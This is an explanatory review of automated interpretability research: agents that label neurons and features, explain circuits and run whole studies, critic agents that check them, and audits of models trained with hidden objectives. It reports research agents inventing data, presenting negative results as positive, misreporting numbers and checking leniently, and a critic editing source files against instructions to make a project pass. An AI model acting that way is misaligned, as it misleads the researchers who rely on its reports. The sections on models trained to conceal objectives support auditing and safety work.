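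### What agents for text gained over one-shot labels

An agent that studies a language model can change specific words in its test inputs, so it doesn't depend on an image editor. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes agents that form hypotheses about hard-to-interpret SAE features, test them on new text and revise them based on the activations. Their labels predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from current automatic methods. One feature that had baffled the researchers turned out to fire on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The paper argues that many supposedly uninterpretable features may only be unsuited to one-shot labeling. But Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi even on the features with the most varied activations, so the benefit may depend on the agent's design or on how researchers choose the hard features.

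Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report larger gains. They had a model write a one-shot label, let an agent running on the same model revise it up to four times, and checked which label ranked first on the seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because one original label competes with up to four revisions. If all the labels for a feature were equally good and luck decided the ranking independently for each, at least one of $k$ revisions would beat the original with probability

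$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

That is 50% for one revision and 80% for four. The right comparison is somewhat below 80%, since some runs stop early and revisions of the same label tend to score alike, but 79% and 83% are still close to what chance alone could produce. With GPT-4o-mini, the original label scored highest 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected if all five labels were equally good, so the typical revision may have been worse. The agent also writes the test prompts from the label being tested, which tends to favor narrow labels. A fairer test would compare only the agent's final label with the original, on text that neither had influenced.

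The other half of the system, which searches for features, doesn't have this problem. A user asks for something like Spanish text, and the program looks for features that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others, using a statistical test that corrects for the large number of features. It discards features with small differences, and a language model screens the rest, leaving 0.2–4.0% of the initial candidates. The surviving features for five language families, and for code, mathematics and harmful content, were significantly more active on the right kind of prompt than on random ones. This shows that the features are related to the subject, but not that a specific label is correct. One surviving feature had a label that didn't mention Spanish, and the agent changed it to say that the feature fires on Spanish verb forms expressing desire.

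*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of one-shot labels, which combine everything a polysemantic neuron does into one description. GPT-4o first writes several broad explanations of a neuron. The system splits these into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #", and groups similar conditions together. For each group, GPT-4o writes eight candidate labels per round, for up to five rounds. A model trained to simulate neurons predicts activations from each candidate, and the system keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

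The refinement raised this correlation by 0.05–0.10 in all 12 layers tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. But the baseline was the system's own unrefined labels, not those of an established one-shot method. The same simulator also selected the labels, from as many as 40 candidates per group, and measured the gain, so some of the gain may come from wording that happens to suit that simulator.

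Unlike the other two agents, NeuronScope gets its feedback from existing passages and doesn't write new ones to test a suspicion, which affects how much its labels can be trusted. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a one-shot label from Choi and colleagues' method says that it fires on the names of American cities, often with a university nearby, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world in any language. The third meaning includes the other two, so the three aren't separate. It also implies that the neuron fires on Paris and Osaka, which an agent that writes its own passages could check in one experiment.

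| System | Compared with | Reported gain | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | Current automatic methods | 7.7% greater prediction accuracy on hard features | Predictions of activations |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | One-shot label by the same model | A revision ranked first for 64–83% of features | Seven automatic scores, on prompts written by the agent |
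| NeuronScope | Its own unrefined labels | Correlation up by 0.05–0.10 | The simulator that also selected the labels |

None of these gains rests on people comparing labels with a known answer, as they did for MAIA.

### The claim that most neurons are legible

A larger test of agent-written labels came out of an argument about whether single neurons have clear jobs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons only seem to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. Most of the field had turned to SAE features because of that appearance. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

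Cammarata's explanation is that neurons gain new triggers by association with earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these triggers were unrelated. On this view, a label that looks like an arbitrary list can still describe a neuron that developed in an orderly way. But people can find a connection between almost any two things once they know both, so a convincing story about a neuron is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of when it will fire.

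The 90% figure is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 study, which Cammarata started. That study counted a neuron only if its label predicted its activations well. The 90% figure is about whether a neuron's activations belong together, which can be true even if nobody has written an accurate label.

Cammarata strongly qualifies the number, which depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at preceding text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number went back in because early reviewers felt lost without one.

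### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

The technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata as a coauthor, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Neurons in this model multiply two weighted sums of the hidden state $h$, after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h)$$

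SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly active in either direction.

The team first tested which activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, which are groups of neurons that the model uses selectively. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. This is a reasonable argument for labels that focus on strong activations, since the weak ones they miss seem to affect the model's predictions less. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on rare text.

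The team next grouped each neuron's strong activations by function. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected, and they treated activations with similar connections as one mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The team accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

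Research agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. The team tested the descriptions in several ways, and three of the results reflect different definitions of a good description.

**Predicting whether a neuron fires.** A judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions name the right general subject, but random text contains few near misses, so the result doesn't show that they get the boundaries right. For example, the description "western American states" could still do well for a neuron that fires on Colorado but not Utah. Even with 95% accuracy, most predicted firings can be false alarms if the neuron rarely fires.

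**Standing in for the neuron.** In the second test, the judge had to predict activations token by token. The team compared the damage from removing a neuron with the damage that remained when these simulated activations took its place. In its strongly active range, the simulation recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. As a formula, with $L$ for the model's prediction error,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{best}}} = 0.73$$

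where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any such replacement could reach. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and that the best possible replacement would bring it back to 2.002. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 would bring it to about 2.004, which is 58% of the total damage. (These errors are invented for illustration.)

This test is more demanding than OpenAI's correlation, which ignores the scale of the predictions. Here, predictions twice as large as they should be would feed the wrong values into the rest of the model. Small errors also matter less if the model doesn't depend on them. Of the three results, this one comes closest to showing that a description captures what the model uses the neuron for, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

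The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A writer with the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to would be very unlikely to manage this. The test also goes beyond the existing evidence, because copying a passage from the sample wouldn't pass. Like other generation tests, though, it can't detect omissions. Text packed with references to Colorado might activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the sample, even if the description left out tornadoes. The result might also depend partly on how many attempts the writer gets.

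The tests make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A description that is far too broad might pass the first test but would usually fail the second, because it would predict activity in the wrong places. All three tests could miss rare modes. Because a model read the descriptions in every test, the results give little evidence about whether a person could use them equally well.

### Objections to the Goodfire results

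Some of the best-known objections predate the technical paper. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Potts co-wrote the 2023 study that found many errors in OpenAI's best-scoring labels. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and said the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

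Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the announced work was not a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The November paper addresses part of Potts's objection, because descriptions that predict and replace activations are more than a hunch, but it doesn't address Hilton's. Someone can have an accurate label for every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce a decision, so the 90% and 0.01% figures could both be right.

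*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) suggests how large that remaining problem is. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stop its error from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure in Goodfire's paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. If 5% of the labels were wrong, an explanation of a single token in the largest model would rely on some 14,000 wrong labels. No reviewer could read them all, so it would matter a great deal whether the errors were random or concentrated in a few subjects.

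In the same study, inneratom-ai questions how far Goodfire's sparsity results apply to other models, since they come from only one. Goodfire's count left out one group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the part that decides which groups of neurons process a token. A neuron that receives only similar tokens will look selective. inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token itself, and plans a separate study to test the 90% claim with labels.

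Other researchers have found some support for the claim by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship program, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. This looks arbitrary until one sees that it adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic label from Choi and colleagues' collection doesn't mention John. So a neuron can be easy to understand while its label is misleading, and an agent that only tests inputs could spend many rounds looking for what the two subjects have in common. (The authors' second post uses neurons to audit finetuned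 models.)

The choice of text may be the most important limitation for safety work. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and asks what text Goodfire used. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to get around safety training, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

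Agents have the same limitation if they start from the strongest activations in ordinary text. They base their first hypotheses on that text, and the sentences they write to test them will tend to be about similar things. An agent's description of a neuron could be accurate for web pages but wrong for jailbreaks, and the agent might never write a prompt that reveals the error. Researchers can address this without changing the agent by including unusual text in its starting evidence and holding out some of that unusual text for the final test.

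## Agents that explain circuits or carry out whole studies

Researchers study circuits to explain how a model's parts work together to produce an answer. Programs can find many of a circuit's components by switching off parts of the model, or replacing their activations, and keeping the parts that affect the answer. Explaining what each component does takes people much longer, and researchers have begun to give this step to agents.

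### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It does this mainly with attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2022 a team of human researchers sorted these heads into groups by role. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John". A third group, the "name movers", then copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

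Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent could produce this kind of explanation. People supply the task, 20 example prompts and the list of components. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 studies each component separately, and Claude then groups the components by the roles it found. The agent has three main tools:

- **Attention patterns** list the earlier tokens that a head looks at.
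- **The logit lens** turns a component's output into a list of the next tokens it favors.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt, then measures how the model's prediction changes.

The first two only suggest what a component might do, so the instructions require the agent to use patching as well.

One of the components is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover. The agent found that the head put more than 80% of its attention on the recipient's name. It proposed five explanations and, to distinguish between them, wrote new prompts that used other verbs ("talked to"), reversed the order of the names, or included three people. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, but doesn't do the same for companies. This description is close to the head's published role and more specific.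 The agent also wrote that the specialization "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments had tested that claim.

### Agreement with six published analyses

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
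| Choosing an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 neuron layers | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's color | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The team also compared the agent's groups with the published ones. Over three runs per task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component. For comparison, the team gave a one-shot system a fixed set of results from the same tools.

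Both systems agreed with the experts fairly often but not consistently. The agent could choose its own experiments, but this did not make it consistently better than the one-shot system.

The scoring may hide some of the agent's advantage. The judge chooses among only two to seven descriptions, so a vague explanation can earn the same credit as a precise one. In the end-year circuit, one published group consists entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of neuron layers, which makes the choice even easier. The score also depends only on the final answer. An agent that checks whether a head responds to companies as well as people gets no credit for the check if the published description doesn't mention companies.

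### When the experts' explanation is wrong

Some disagreements came from errors or gaps in the published analyses. One analysis called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

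In the box task, the published analysis assigned 40 heads the role of fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that only 12 gave the correct object their strongest attention more than half the time. One did so in 2% of cases. A head can contribute without giving the correct object its strongest attention, so some of the other 28 may still help fetch it. But one description doesn't fit all 40 heads equally well, and an agent that correctly reports the differences will lose points for disagreeing with the published analysis.

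### Memorized answers and lucky guesses

An agent can also agree with the experts because its model was trained on their paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect-object circuit without showing it any experimental results. In the answer they print, Claude lists heads by layer and number and puts 16 of the 18 in the correct groups. GPT-5, which served as the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

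The team could easily have missed the problem without this direct question, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its experiments, rarely used the published terms, and still made mistakes. One of the few visible signs was that the one-shot system called head 9.9 a "name mover".

Claude also made a good guess about the box circuit, which it said it didn't know. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, and that later heads find the right box and copy the object to the end. This broadly resembles the published explanation. There are a limited number of sensible ways to do such a simple task, so a model familiar with the field can get close without running an experiment.

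To measure how much the two systems relied on evidence, the researchers mixed each tool's results with a randomly shuffled copy:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The systems receive the real results at $\alpha = 0$ and only noise at $\alpha = 1$. If Claude were reciting the published answer, noise should make little difference. On the indirect-object task, accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the results.

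The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Mary" keeps 0.4, and about 0.4 goes to a random token. The real signal falls on the recipient in every prompt, while the false signal falls on different tokens, so Claude could still find the pattern by comparing prompts. It could equally have filled the gaps from memory. The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either, because a model that knows the right answer may still abandon it when the evidence contradicts it.

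### Testing the groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also developed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team swaps two sets of weights separately: those that decide where a head looks (KQ) and those that decide what it copies (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

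JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Each head then gets a silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for five of the circuits, with each system's best run in brackets:

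| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | –0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | –0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | –0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | –0.18 | 0.16 | –0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colors | –0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes | –0.24 | 0.17 | –0.13 (–0.09) | –0.09 (–0.08) |

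Both systems did better than random grouping on every circuit, but neither beat the experts on average. The agent scored higher than the one-shot system on two circuits and lower on three, though most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the best runs beat the experts, most clearly on the acronym circuit, which has only eight heads. Each system had 15 attempts at grouping them.

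The swap test doesn't depend on expert opinion, which makes it useful for choosing among several runs. But it doesn't measure whether the description of a group is correct, and it gives a memorized grouping the same score as one the agent discovered.

### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can avoid most of the memorization problem by building circuits that nobody has published an analysis of. The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* has 84 small networks trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. The programs give the correct role of each of the 163 components. It omits the indirect-object task because that task is too well known.

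The researchers ran their agent, HYVE, with four language models. For each component, it chose one of five general roles and wrote a description. It also worked out what the whole circuit does. Two judges scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
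| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task for the whole circuit | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents did much better than they would have by always guessing the most common role, which applies to 44% of components. The component descriptions were considerably weaker. The task scores look better partly because the agents also see examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. They can often recognize sorting from those examples without understanding how the network sorts.

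The stronger models usually started with a reasonable hypothesis but went wrong when they tested it. They planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or never settled the question. In a separate trial on a published Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly, though memorization could again explain the result.

### Sorting the features in an attribution graph

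Researchers can also start from a single prompt and build an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. A graph may contain hundreds of features, so people make it readable by sorting related ones into groups called supernodes, which can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do this sorting instead.

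One example prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". A good annotation should include a group of features for Texas, which isn't mentioned in the prompt. GPT-5 mini first labels each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups based on the labels of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It is instructed to keep features that represent Texas separate from features that make Gemma output "Texas". Annotating a small graph costs about five cents, and a large one about 60.

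The model runs no experiments, so it is not an agent. The researchers compared the model's feature groups with human ones on 15 graphs, using two tests. In the first, a judge had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group. In the second, the judge had to find the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the passages |
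|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favors GPT-5 mini because the judge has to match feature labels, and GPT-5 mini made its groups by reading the same kind of labels. Human annotators also look at the rest of the graph. On the second test, the human and automatic groups did about equally well. The results support the claim that the automatic groups are as coherent as human ones, but not that they are better.

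The method also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Turning these groups off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, which is good evidence that the model uses them. The instructions may have helped, since they give "say California" as an example of a good group name.

The results were much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had labels that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most labels just listed digits or other symbols in the prompt. In a sample of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. A group of features that all fire on the digit 4 is coherent, but it doesn't explain how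 the model adds.

Automated annotation may be more useful for choosing what people should study. Patel and colleagues used it to annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would have taken a person at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs for signs of interesting computation, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to read. They found two interesting. In one, the model being studied was given "the highway begins to follow the North" and predicted "Fork". River features were active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. The features may instead have been active because "North Fork" is a common river name. A person would have to run a steering experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

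### Scribe and the faults of research agents

In a whole study, the agent also decides what to investigate and writes up the result. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent the company built on 2025 models. Scribe runs code in a notebook, a file that keeps the code, its output and written comments together. The agent can fix one failed step without reloading a large model, and a reviewer can see which code produced each figure.

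In an early test, researchers gave Scribe a DNA model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They asked it only to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. It found, among others, feature 2812, which fires on stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Human researchers had already found and published the same feature, and the agent may have seen that publication in training. But it also plotted the feature's activity along the genome, so a reviewer could check the result without relying on the agent's description.

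Scribe's failures mostly made its results look better than they were. Goodfire describes three kinds:

- **Invented data.** When the agent couldn't download a dataset or fix a bug, it sometimes generated artificial data and plotted the trend it expected to see.
- **Negative results presented as positive.** It called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in 100 that worked.
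- **Bugs mistaken for discoveries.** It accepted results such as 100% accuracy that should have made it look for an error.

Software agents can run a test suite to see whether their code works, but research agents have no comparable way to check whether a conclusion is right or to decide when to accept that an idea has failed. Goodfire expected better models to solve many of these problems, and said that in the meantime human checking was the main limit on how much the agents could do.

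### Whether newer agents make the same mistakes

The 2026 evidence suggests that agents now rarely invent data outright but still often describe their work inaccurately.

Tan and colleagues built the most relevant benchmark for interpretability, in which ten agents search for the feature that best represents a concept. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that separate the concept from similar text, close to the experts' 98.9. When the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts.

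Some agents designed good experiments. Claude Opus 5 found a promising feature for cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it fired on the letters "cat". But when the same model looked for a Portuguese feature, it chose one that it had measured as more active on English (4.50) than on Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for medical symptoms that fired strongly on a patient history with no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible.

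The largest study of complete research papers comes from outside interpretability. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open problems each from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists who had worked on the original research set the conditions that a good follow-up paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check:

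| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The code contains fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

A single violation was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so it might have favored its own papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. That model passed twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had, but ranked the companies in the same order. The differences between groups of agents are therefore more reliable than the exact pass rates.

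Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from the wrong experiment, run or measure. For example, a paper might give the accuracy from one training run as the result of another. These errors can mislead readers as badly as invented numbers, and they are harder to catch because the numbers look real.

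Agents also check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient checking in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods under two settings, but its code included them under only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program relied on the incomplete list in the code, so it reported that all 41 experiments were done.

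Even when an agent sees a weakness, it may not fix it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two studies in which agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. In one, the human expert's main criticism was that the paper drew a broad conclusion from limited experiments. The agent had made a similar point in its own final review. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement but reported the problem or settled for a weaker solution instead of continuing to work on it.

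### Critic agents

If agents are too lenient with their own work, a second agent can check it. Goodfire has used critic agents to review finished experiments, to watch running ones and interrupt shortcuts, and to discuss an experiment with the researcher while it runs. In one case, GPT-5 read the record of a session and found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested an AI critic on 30 interpretability projects, 20 done by an agent built on Scribe and 10 by people. The critic read each report, reran the code, and tried the findings on new data or another model. Human experts went through the same checklist and found 87 problems. The critic caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the experts had missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the critic usually took half an hour to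 an hour.

In one especially clear case, the critic caught an agent presenting a negative result as positive. The agent was replicating the indirect-object study and wrote that its results "strongly support[ed]" the hypothesis, although its circuit scored –4.2% on the test of whether the circuit could do the task. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on the published conclusion it had seen in training. If so, memorization can distort a replication even when the agent runs all the experiments.

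The 51 extra problems may include false alarms. The researchers ran the critic three times and counted every problem it reported in any run, while only one expert reviewed each project. The experts, who also co-wrote the study, still rated the critic's reviews above 4.7 out of 5.

The critic overlooked 20 problems that people found. For example, in one project an agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of tasks, when the figure came from translation alone. In early trials, the critic also edited source files to make a project pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to block its access to the files. Sometimes it ran only part of the code or changed it without saying so. Readers therefore need a log of the critic's actions as well as its report.

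The full version of the critic, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for the raw outputs and a record of which run produced each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87–95% of numbers taken from the wrong source. They wrote a program that also compares the text around the number with the description of each result. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it could approve only about a quarter of the total. Most of the others were also correct, so a failed match is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error.

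The log of failed attempts should include the original plan and every run, even those that crashed or gave a disappointing result. Readers would judge a finding that worked on one input out of 100 very differently if they could see the other 99 results. Comparing the plan with the completed runs would also have exposed Claude Fable 5's missing experiments.

The right controls depend on the claim. If an agent says that a circuit matters for a task, the reviewer should compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing the same number of random components. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. If the circuit has already been published, the reviewer should also test what the agent's underlying model can recall about it, as Haklay and colleagues did.

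A second agent should repeat the study from the instructions and data, without seeing the first agent's report. Bai and colleagues used such a rerun to find that an agent had tested its acronym circuit on only the first 20 examples and had not reported this. The agent's reported correlation was 0.66, and the rerun on the full data gave 0.72. Goodfire treats agreement between parallel agents as a form of replication, but copies of one model may have memorized the same published result, so a different model is better for the rerun.

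The reviewer can test the checking agent too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents, altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results, and had an auditor look for the errors in each agent's records. A lab that does this with its own reports can measure how many false claims its checking agent catches before relying on it.

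## Finding hidden behavior in a model with automated explanations

Researchers can train a behavior into a model on purpose and test whether an investigator finds it. The result leaves less room for dispute than a label score of 0.8, because the investigator either finds the behavior or doesn't. The test also covers more of the work than scoring labels does, since the investigator has to decide where to look, make sense of the evidence and commit to a conclusion.

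### A model with a secret objective

Anthropic made one widely used test case from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers during training. Anthropic's researchers wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. They trained Haiku on these documents, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to act on biases that nobody had reinforced. Its hidden objective is to please reward models, so an investigator who reports only that it puts chocolate in recipes has found an effect of the objective but not the objective itself.

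In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes an agent that investigated a model with this objective. The agent could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. It identified the objective in 13% of runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate runs, the rate rose to 42%.

Pooling tripled the success rate, but it could have done more. If runs succeeded independently, at least one run in ten would find the objective with probability

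$$1-(1-0.13)^{10} \approx 75\%$$

A rate of 42% is about what four independent runs would give. Either the runs tended to fail in the same way, or some found the right answer and the pooling agent missed it.

The same project produced two other agents. One writes tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Anthropic also used it to audit Claude 4 and found that the model tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state.

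### Fifty-six models that do not confess

One model with one hidden behavior is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or synthetic documents, and used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, which gives four models per behavior.

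The training against confession was necessary because without it, models that had learned from documents confessed on 51% of test questions, and models that had learned from conversations confessed on 9%. The more effective of the two methods of this training cut these rates to 2% and 1%.

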